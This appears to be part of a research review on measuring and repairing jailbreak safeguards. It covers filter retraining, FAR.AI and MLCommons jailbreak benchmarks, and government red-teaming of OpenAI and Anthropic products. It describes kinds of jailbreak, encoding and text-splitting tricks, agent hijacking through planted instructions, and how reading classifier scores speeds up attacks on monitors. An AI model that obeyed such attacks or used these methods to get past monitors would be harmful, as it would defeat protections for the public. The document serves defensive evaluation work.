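In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer could learn from seeing one successful example of each of six published kinds of jailbreak. A language model described the method behind each example and made 1,000 attempts to write similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained an input filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on these attacks mixed with harmless prompts, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

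Averaged over three target models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the kinds the filter had seen and by 93.6% for unseen variants. These drops are relative, so a success rate of 50% would fall to about 0.2% for the kinds it had seen and 3% for unseen variants.

Most of the benefit came from the generated attacks. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on only the original examples, repeated to make up for their smaller number, the average ASR across both test sets was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of generated attacks.

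The "unseen" variants were only modifications of the same six methods, such as a different encoding or a longer prompt, and Peng and colleagues chose them in advance. Nobody adjusted their attacks in response to the retrained filter's blocks. Xin and colleagues' small test of an attack adapted to OpenAI's filter suggests that such adjustments could matter a lot.

The small increase in refusals also calls for some caution. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and drew the harmless training prompts from the same collection. They acknowledge that the filter may have partly learned what WildChat looks like. A company's own customers might see more false positives.

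Changing a filter can be quicker than retraining the model because the filter has only one job. Retraining a model to refuse a new attack may also change how it writes code or answers medical questions, so the developer has to check for that. Sharma and colleagues tried training a model on successful attacks and found that the training didn't generalize reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. With a filter, they could revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the filter without collecting data by hand.

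The probe in the newer design has less of this independence because it reads the internal activations of one particular model. A new version of the model will probably need a new probe. Training a probe takes little compute, but the developer would still have to test the new model and probe together.

### What to retest, and how long a repair takes

After retraining a filter, the developer should rerun the reported attack, variants of it that weren't in the training data, and older attacks. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping a set of older attacks, because a new filter can look better overall but be much weaker than the old one against one method.

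Testers need to measure false positives both on ordinary traffic and on harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. The original filters raised the refusal rate in general use by only 0.38 percentage points but blocked 26% of difficult chemistry questions, so testing only ordinary traffic would have missed the people most affected.

The retest also has to cover the deployed product. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed the bug that released 128 extra tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues report that other infrastructure bugs created working jailbreaks during their development and testing. They also found that developers who rely only on automated tests can end up fitting the filter to a limited set of cases, so people still need to attack the new version from time to time.

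None of these studies measured how long a fix takes. Peng and colleagues' experiment begins when the developer already has a successful attack and knows its type. In a live product, someone first has to find the attack among ordinary traffic or receive a report, and then reproduce it. After retraining, the developer has to test the new filter and release it. Peng and colleagues say their method depends on fast detection and fast deployment, and they warn that it suits harms that require long use of a jailbroken model better than harms that a single answer could cause.

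Anthropic's own record doesn't show how long it took to fix a reported attack. Anthropic kept the filters fixed during the public challenge so that participants had a stable target, and published the successor eleven months later. It could have updated its deployed filters at any point in between, so the eleven months don't measure repair time. Measuring that would require the dates when the attack was reported, when the retrained filter went live, and when the original attack failed against it.

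## FAR.AI and MLCommons: ranking products with their filters on

Anthropic could run the same attacks with its filters off and on because it owns the filters. An outside tester with an ordinary account can't switch them off, so they have to attack the product with its filters on. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tested products from four companies this way in the summer of 2026 and ranked them by how much it cost to break each one. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, ranked eight models that anyone can download by how well they resisted jailbreaks. It describes no vendor filter around those models, so its ranking is of limited use for judging a filtered product.

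### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because companies tend to patch widely circulated wording. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, for instance inside a fictional document, and 21 add context or pressure, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and the remaining six are fixed follow-up messages.

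An attack combines one of the 23 carriers with some of the others. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

The attacks were tested on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half the goals were technical requests that would be harmful whatever the asker's intent, and half stated the harmful purpose openly. In each domain, testers first tried an attack on eight goals. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. Few of the attacks found by random search worked in several domains.

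A language model graded the answers, passing only those that complied, were relevant, and contained at least half of the harmful points in a rubric. Team members labelled 600 answers themselves and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly across goals, an attack that worked on every goal would score only about 76%, barely above the threshold. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks.

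| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert-guided pool was half the size of the random one, so the expert's advantage is larger than the raw counts show. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two pools together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok. Many are probably close variants, since they all draw on the same 67 parts.

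### What the dollar figures measure

A single ASR can hide the difference between a product with a few complete failures and one with many scattered ones. Suppose two products each have an ASR of 2%, averaged over attacks and goals. In the first, 2% of the attacks work on every goal. In the second, every attack works on 2% of the goals. Someone trying attacks at random will find a universal jailbreak for the first product after about 50 tries, but will never find one for the second.

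FAR.AI's results without any jailbreak show the same problem. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply was harmful. Gemini and Sol each answered one of the 360 requests, so they look equally safe on that test. When the team tried jailbreaks, it found 249 universal ones for Gemini and none for Sol.

The costs in the table are simple averages, which divide the money FAR.AI spent attacking a product by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Working backwards, the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first that works:

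expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

This attacker tries each candidate attack on eight goals and drops any that fails on more than half. It then tests the rest on about 100 goals. The model also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten working attacks that share one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones.

This attacker would spend between $102 and $206 to break Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 to break Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak for either product. FAR.AI's headline that both products broke "for under $300" is true of the average cost, but not of Gemini's cost under this more realistic model of an attacker.

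Grok's weakest domain changes too. In FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cyber is its cheapest domain to break, at $24. For the modelled attacker, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The correction for near-duplicates may explain this, if many of the cyber jailbreaks were versions of the same idea. The order of the four products stays the same.

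Unlike ASR, cost depends on what the company charges, so a company that doubled its API prices would double the cost of breaking its product without making it any safer. FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker already has its toolkit, so the figures are more useful for comparing products than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

Timm and colleagues report that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol this way would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. They use the "rule of three" from statistics. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 would, so an attacker would need to try more than 333 on average. But if three in 1,000 did work, one attacker in ten would find one within the first 35 tries.

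The $14,200 figure looks doubtful. It appears in all 12 cases where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok, so it seems to be a common ceiling rather than an estimate for each product. It's also too high for Grok. By the rule of three, a search that finds nothing supports a minimum average cost of a third of what the search cost. The whole random search on Grok cost about $3,700 across five domains, so it can't support a minimum much above $1,200 for biology. Timm and colleagues don't report what they spent on Fable 5 and Sol, so readers can't repeat the check for those two.

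FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "more than a hundredfold" depends on this figure, but the jailbreak counts are good evidence without it. The same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two products and none on the other two, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

### What "no jailbreak found" supports

All 1,500 attacks were static, with even the follow-up messages fixed in advance. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the team left out adaptive attacks because it wanted a minimum that any product should meet, not the hardest possible test. Adaptive attacks also cost more to run, because each one needs its own search against the live product.

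The result for Fable 5 and Sol therefore applies to an attacker who recombines known techniques and doesn't learn from failures. That attacker will probably give up and try another product. The result is weak evidence about more persistent attackers. UK AISI's automated attack had already beaten Anthropic's classifiers in February 2026, and Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn Fable 5 in June because of a jailbreak. Gleave himself thinks a determined expert could break Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards in weeks.

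Adaptive attacks can also change the order of a ranking, so a product's place in a static ranking may not predict its place in an adaptive one. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models both with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. GPT-5.4's ASR rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from about 18% to 73%. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which did relatively badly on single prompts, had the lowest ASR in the conversations, at about 8%. Cisco tested older models than FAR.AI did and used different harmful requests, so its numbers don't carry over to FAR.AI's ranking.

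Reasoning settings also affect test results. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its ASR in Cisco's conversations by more than 40 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. A customer who chooses a lower level to save money may get a product that is less resistant to jailbreaks than the one on the leaderboard.

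### Which safeguards were active

FAR.AI used the companies' ordinary APIs, so whatever safeguards each company applies to API customers were on. Timm and colleagues don't list them. The best clue is how many requests without a jailbreak each API rejected before the model wrote anything. The figures below average the two halves of the goal set.

| Plain harmful requests blocked by the API | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
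|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies block most plain biology requests, and biology is the only domain where random search broke none of the products. The filters may be the reason, and Gleave's account is consistent with that. He says developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it and because the line between harmful and harmless questions is clearer there. In the older talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his government team took about five hours to unlock biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

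The other columns fit that explanation less well. Sol blocked only 1% of plain chemistry requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for chemistry on Sol. The model's refusals or an output filter may have stopped the attacks, or the input filter may react more to jailbreak wording than to the plain request. Grok blocked 39% of chemistry requests, but chemistry was still the cheapest domain for the modelled attacker to break.

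Timm and colleagues published these block rates only for plain requests. For attacks, they counted a success when the whole system produced a harmful answer. Blocks and refusals therefore both lowered the attack success rate (ASR), and the published results don't separate them.

They also don't say whether any company suspended an account during the tests, although the first stage alone sent 60,000 harmful prompts to each product. A company that suspended the testers will have made its product look stronger than it was. If no company did, account monitoring failed to stop a customer sending harmful prompts in bulk, unless FAR.AI had arranged permission. Gleave considers bans a weak defence at present because resellers make new accounts cheap, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. FAR.AI's cost estimates exclude the cost of replacing banned accounts.

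The leaderboard doesn't measure false positives either, so Fable 5's perfect row in the table is hard to judge. Gleave recalls that the product treated a question about how sake is fermented as a biology question and passed it to an older Claude model. This is only one anecdote, but brewers and biologists would want to know how often it happens.

### The Minimal Standard and the time to fix

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, developers must make sure that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet it. A product that passes isn't necessarily secure, since the standard covers only static attacks and a few kinds of harm.

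The standard specifies a result but lets developers choose how to achieve it, so in principle they could meet it with refusal training alone. Timm and colleagues instead recommend several layers of defense, including monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activations, and independent input and output filters that can read encoded text and consider the whole conversation. They also recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing jailbreaks in combination rather than one at a time. Gleave would start by monitoring the reasoning, because in his experience even a jailbroken model tends to write openly about the harmful thing it is about to do.

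How long these fixes would take is less clear than FAR.AI's launch post implies when it describes every weakness as fixable with defences that other companies already use. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work, starting when Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. A company that already has a good filter can retrain it quickly on a new jailbreak, but a company that has to build the filter first should probably plan for a year.

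FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy of the report before publishing it, so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The report includes no replies from them and no retest of a repaired product, although FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out. Gleave says developers have reacted very differently to jailbreaks his group reported in the past. Without naming them, he says one developer answered, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as its top priority.

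FAR.AI came closest to a retest when it tested Grok 4.5 about two weeks after Grok 4.3. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. SpaceXAI seems to have made Grok harder to jailbreak mainly in biology, but the whole model changed between the tests, so the improvement could have come from the model or from a filter.

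Part of any delay in fixing a jailbreak comes before the developer knows about it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

### What MLCommons tested

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They ran the models through Together AI, a hosting company, and mention no filter in front of them. They left out closed products such as Claude and Gemini, partly because the owners' terms may forbid this kind of testing and partly to control who keeps copies of the secret prompts. They expect models with filters to do better, but they didn't test that in this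 release.

The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories that range from weapons to defamation. Each model received every request in plain form and again after rewriting by known jailbreak methods. As in FAR.AI's test, the attacks were static. The main result is the resilience gap, which MLCommons introduced in its *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers with attacks

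Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons capable of mass harm.

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a safe model. A model that goes from 1% unsafe answers to 10% under attack has a gap of 9 points, while one that goes from 20% to 25% has a gap of 5 but gives more than twice as many unsafe answers under attack. The 11 categories likewise all have between about 15% and 23% unsafe answers under attack, so most of the variation in their gaps comes from how safe the answers were without an attack.

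Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* nevertheless describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards as brittle, and warns that a single fixed attack can work on many requests. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the model to write most of their harmful goals. A model can have a negative gap without being robust, because MLCommons averages over all its attacks and an attacker needs only the most effective one.

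### Why attacks seemed to make sexual content safer

Sexual content was the only category in which the share of unsafe answers fell, from 20.31% without attacks to 17.67% with them. Maple and colleagues don't explain this result specifically, but they point out that a category with a high starting rate has less room to get worse. That could account for a small rise but not for a fall.

They do suggest reasons for the negative gaps of whole models, and the same reasons could apply here. A model may misinterpret a disguised request and give a harmless answer. The automatic grader may miss the harm in a disguised answer and pass it as safe. The model may also detect the jailbreak and refuse, whatever request it contains. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

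Chance explains the 2.64-point fall at least as well. The 20.31% comes from only 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models), 39 of them unsafe. Its standard error is about 2.9 points, which is more than the whole fall, and the real uncertainty is larger because all eight models answered the same 24 requests.

The scoring rules may also contribute. In most categories, an answer counts as unsafe if it gives practical help or treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. For sexual content and privacy, only practical help counts. Role-play attacks are good at getting a model to go along with a harmful scenario, which would raise the unsafe rate in the other categories even when the answer gives no practical help. Privacy also had one of the smallest gaps, at 2.89 points, which is consistent with this explanation.

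MLCommons ran 12 attacks but reports results for 11, because it found during validation that a limitation in the grader affected the twelfth. Maple and colleagues don't say what the limitation was. The excluded attack was the only one in its category, "Content Framing & Deception", so the results don't cover that kind of jailbreak.

The grader's error rates are high even for the other attacks. On answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because even a perfect model would then have an unsafe rate of 37.9%, and the benchmark reports 11% and 19%. The labelled answers must have been unusually hard to grade, so nobody can use the error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but argue that the grader is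 stable enough for comparing models.

### What a buyer can learn from each

FAR.AI is the more useful source for a company choosing between hosted products, because it tested the products the company would buy and published results for each domain. Its ranking gives buyers good reason to worry about Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro if weapons or cyberattacks are their main concern. It can't help them choose between Fable 5 and Sol, because both scored zero, and it doesn't cover everyday harms such as hate speech or self-harm.

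MLCommons does cover those, and its results suit a company that plans to download a model and run it without a vendor's filter. But it publishes only an overall grade and gap for each model, and is withholding results for individual categories until it can give margins of error, so a buyer who cares mostly about self-harm can't tell which of the eight models handles it best.

Neither design isolates the filter's effect, because neither changes the filter while keeping the model the same. FAR.AI compares products that differ in both filter and model. MLCommons compares plain requests with attacks on the same system, so a filter would be present for both or absent for both. If a future version included a filtered product that scored only slightly worse under attack, the cause could be a filter that recognises jailbreaks or a model trained to refuse them.

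Fable 5 is the extreme case because its API blocked all 360 plain harmful requests before the model wrote anything. FAR.AI's baseline therefore doesn't show how many the model itself would have refused. That number would matter to anyone who reached the same model through a route with weaker filters, and to Anthropic if an attacker got past the filter. An outside tester can't find it out unless Anthropic agrees to switch the filter off.

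## OpenAI, Anthropic and two government institutes: testing with safeguards selectively switched off

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI let testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attack their models with some safeguards switched off. Unlike FAR.AI, these testers could often see which layer had stopped an attack. They also reported weaknesses while the products were still in development. Both companies have published much more about what they fixed than about how well the fixes worked.

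### What OpenAI let AISI see and switch off

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT Agent can browse the web, run code and use a customer's connected accounts.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage filter, called a monitor, that checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer. A fast classifier flags text about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see it.

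A miss at either stage lets harmful text through. In OpenAI's own tests, the first stage caught 96% of biology text, and the second caught 84% of the dangerous text in a deliberately difficult sample. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether the first stage missed the subject, the second misclassified the text, or the text never reached the monitor.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the access that UK AISI had. OpenAI gives the purpose of only some of this access, but the purpose of the rest is easy to infer.

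| Access | What it let testers isolate |
|---|---|
| Prototype safeguards | Whether a new version stops an attack that beat the last one |
| Helpful-only models | The filters' effect, with the model's refusals reduced or removed |
| Internal policy on biological misuse | Whether the filter made a mistake or correctly applied a rule that allows the answer |
| The monitor's written reasoning | Why the filter let a text through |
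| Selected mitigations switched off | Which layer stopped a failed attack |
| Account bans suspended | The response to each prompt, whatever the account had sent before |

Testers need the policy text to tell a safeguard failure from content the policy allows. In a separate campaign, 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 16 of which scored above its internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it either patched each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

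Switching layers off one at a time helps show which of them stopped an attack. Suppose an attack fails on the complete product, and the tester repeats it once without the refusals and once without the monitor. If it works without the monitor, the monitor had stopped it. If it fails both times, either layer can stop it alone, which is what a company hopes for from layered defences. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three attacks that beat some layers but not all of them. A tester who looked only at final answers would have recorded three failed attacks without learning that they had beaten some of the layers.

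OpenAI's account doesn't include success rates for AISI's runs in the different configurations. In 2026, OpenAI did publish one comparison of success rates across configurations, from its own automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the model's system card, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, then ran the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

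| Configuration | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability, so the safeguards account for nearly all of the drop from 83.0% to 10.0%. But these are success rates for whole tasks, and each task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If a task took 200 calls, a single block ended it, and each call had the same independent chance of passing, then each call would have passed about 99% of the time. A filter can therefore stop most long tasks even if it lets nearly every step through. The same filter would be much less effective against an attacker who needs only one answer. The final 0% applies only to this jailbreak, after OpenAI had worked on stopping it.

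### What privileged access does to a result

Inside access makes the search for weaknesses faster. A tester who can read why the monitor flagged an attack, and whose account stays open after every failed attempt, can correct the attack where an outsider would have to guess. OpenAI says real attackers have none of these resources and would find it much harder to reach some of the failures that AISI found.

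OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but it's probably right about the difficulty of finding an attack. The claim applies less to using one, because once somebody has written down a jailbreak, a person with an ordinary account may be able to send it without seeing the monitor's reasoning. AISI's early rounds used an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. The seven universal attacks AISI identified over four rounds also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

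Under these conditions, a failed attack is more informative than a successful one, because if experts can't get past a monitor while reading its reasoning, most outsiders probably can't either.

Component tests can also make a product look safer than it is, because a good filter can't block text that never reaches it. AISI found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave OpenAI's product without triggering moderation. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed these faults. OpenAI fixed them by reconfiguring the product; retraining the classifiers wouldn't have helped.

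A component test therefore needs to be paired with an end-to-end test in which the refusals, filters and bans work as they would for a customer. The end-to-end test also has to record everything the user sees, because a test harness that saved only the final answer would miss forbidden information shown before that answer was blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT Agent could briefly show forbidden biological information in a summary of its reasoning before the monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI considered the risk limited because it didn't expect those summaries to be detailed enough to cause harm.

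OpenAI partly combined the two kinds of test in 2026. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked GPT-5.6 through a custom connection that behaved like the product but also showed them the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. Their attacks had to get past the product's normal blocking, so a successful attack was evidence about the whole system. The time they needed doesn't show how long an outsider without that information would take.

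Azure's filter may get similar attention, since UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes safeguard testing.

### Moderation flags as a result

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of the 2025 work. Universal attacks that got past all the moderation now needed sophisticated techniques. While developing these attacks, AISI set off many moderation flags, which the monitor records when a text appears to break the rules.

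An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how many flagged attempts a jailbreak took to develop. In a hypothetical example, two jailbreaks both work on every harmful request, but one took five flagged attempts to develop and the other took 500. If the company bans an account after 20 flags, the first attacker needs one account and the second needs 25. Both jailbreaks have an ASR of 100%, but the second is much harder to develop without being noticed.

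Suspending the bans lets testers count all the flags and work out afterwards what different ban rules would have done. If bans had been on, the second attacker's test would have ended after 20 flags, and the log would have shown only that the attack had failed.

OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag anyone developing such an attack and eventually lead to a ban. This is a prediction, because AISI tested with bans turned off. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags AISI set off or how many lead to a ban.

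The ChatGPT Agent system card reports a small, two-day test of enforcement in which OpenAI sent red-teaming traffic through its usual review process. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. The process can therefore catch people who attack the product heavily. OpenAI doesn't say how long the reviews took or what the red-teamers had obtained by then. The test also can't show how often staff would ban innocent customers, since everyone in the sample was a red-teamer.

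Some flags are mistakes, so users could be wrongly banned. On OpenAI's difficult test set, about 35% of the texts the reasoning monitor flagged were acceptable. The share could be higher or lower in ordinary biology traffic, because it has fewer dangerous requests but also fewer borderline ones.

Flags are also less useful against someone who copies or buys a finished jailbreak, since that person skips the trial and error. A test report should therefore give both the number of flags raised before the first success and the number raised when the finished attack is used on new requests. The second number matters more once a jailbreak has spread. In either case, flags offer little protection if attackers can replace banned accounts cheaply, which Gleave says they currently can.

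### From vulnerability report to repair

AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built custom configurations so that AISI could follow up on its findings. OpenAI published the system card on 17 July, after four rounds of attacks and patches. If those rounds began in May, each took about two or three weeks, including the time AISI spent attacking.

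AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of repair:

- Product engineering changes the software around the model and the filters. The configuration faults seem to belong here.
- Policy enforcement fixes change how the system applies its rules. OpenAI gives no example, but presumably the right rule existed and the system applied it wrongly.
- Classifier training improves how well the filters recognise harmful text.

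A developer can confirm the first kind of repair fairly directly, by resending the text through the same route and checking that the monitor receives it. Confirming that classifier training worked is harder. OpenAI improved its monitors using universal jailbreaks that AISI had found by hand and with automated methods, and tested them on the same jailbreaks. A better score on those jailbreaks doesn't show that the monitors would catch a new attack.

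OpenAI has a standing team that repairs problems found after launch. The team may check that a jailbreak is reproducible, confirm that the filters missed it, patch the automated systems, update the policy and tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. The published description sets no deadline for these steps.

OpenAI said it had patched all seven universal attacks and would give AISI the updated system for further testing. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this left it unclear how hard new vulnerabilities were to find. AISI's later view that universal attacks had become harder to develop partly answers that question, although the public learned of it from OpenAI.

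### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-known finding concerns attacks on users rather than users' attempts to get harmful information. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent and found two previously unknown software flaws. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access during a session, and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

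CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because the product's other protections would stop them. On further analysis, it combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which planted instructions take over an agent's behaviour. The combined attack bypassed several of the AI-based protections and worked about 50% of the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

Similarly, Azure's filter could have hidden a weakness in Fox's shopping assistant. If CAISI had rated each flaw only by whether an attacker could exploit it through the existing protections, it would have rated both as harmless. Testing with those protections switched off could have shown what the flaws allowed before anyone worked out how to reach them. A serious flaw that looks unreachable is also worth repairing, because the protection in front of it may fail later.

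CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. That doesn't show how quickly a company can repair a filter. Developers can often fix a software flaw by changing a specific piece of code, then rerun the attack to check. Rerunning one attack is weak evidence that a classifier has been fixed, because the weakness may cover thousands of ways to phrase a request.

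OpenAI doesn't say which part of the chain it fixed. Fixing the software flaws would have stopped this attack even if the hijacking method still worked, so the one-day figure doesn't show that OpenAI made the agent harder to hijack.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) came out on the same day as OpenAI's account. It covers both institutes' tests of Constitutional Classifiers before and after Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

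The testers received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one defence after another. They could also use the helpful-only versions as a reference for judging how harmful an answer was. Anthropic shared the design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities, and a detailed policy that included specific prohibited requests.

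It also showed the testers the classifiers' scores in real time, which greatly helps an adaptive attack. An outsider usually learns only whether the filter blocked a prompt. A tester who sees a score fall from 0.95 to 0.80 knows that the last change helped, even though the filter still blocks the prompt, and can try more changes like it. The test is therefore better for finding the classifier's weak points than for estimating the effort an outsider would need.

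| What the testers found | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
| Planted text that misled early classifiers, such as a false claim of human review | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards |
| Requests disguised with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved detection of encoded text |
| Universal jailbreaks that split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
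| An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve its safeguards |

The restructuring is the most significant change. Anthropic decided that the design allowed a whole class of similar attacks, so it changed the design instead of training the classifiers to recognise that one encoding. This account doesn't describe the new structure, which may be the exchange classifier that Anthropic built against similar disguises.

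Such a redesign probably takes much longer than retraining, but Anthropic gives no dates for the reports or the repairs. It says only that the teams were in daily contact during critical phases. The work described in the last row of the table seems to have been unfinished when Anthropic published.

### AISI's five steps and the example safety case

The AI Security Institute had set out how it thinks developers should evaluate safeguards against misuse in February 2025. Its principles form a five-step process:

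1. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind, and what it assumes about them.
2. It lists the planned safeguards. These include measures that stop users getting harmful behaviour from the system, measures that keep dangerous users out, and measures that keep the protection effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards work, and has third parties collect or assess some of it.
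4. It plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear after launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and ideally shares its reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

Red-team results belong in the third step, but they are hard to interpret without the first. Seven universal attacks clearly violate a requirement that none exist, but they might be compatible with a requirement that a novice can't develop one before losing their account. To find out, the testers would need to know how many flags each attack set off.

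The five steps leave open how much resistance is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this question with the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that people can test.

In the example, the broad claim is that a model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. Red-teamers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so they can test parts separately and combine the results. An "uplift model" then uses this estimate, tests of the model's dangerous capabilities, and assumptions about who might attack to estimate how far the safeguards would deter real misuse.

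This approach uses more of the AISI findings than an attack success rate (ASR) does. A ban slows an attacker down, so the calculation can include flags even when the attack eventually succeeds. The approach is weakest where it combines the separate results, because that step assumes the product connects its safeguards properly. The configuration faults AISI found show that it may not, so at least one test has to use the product as deployed.

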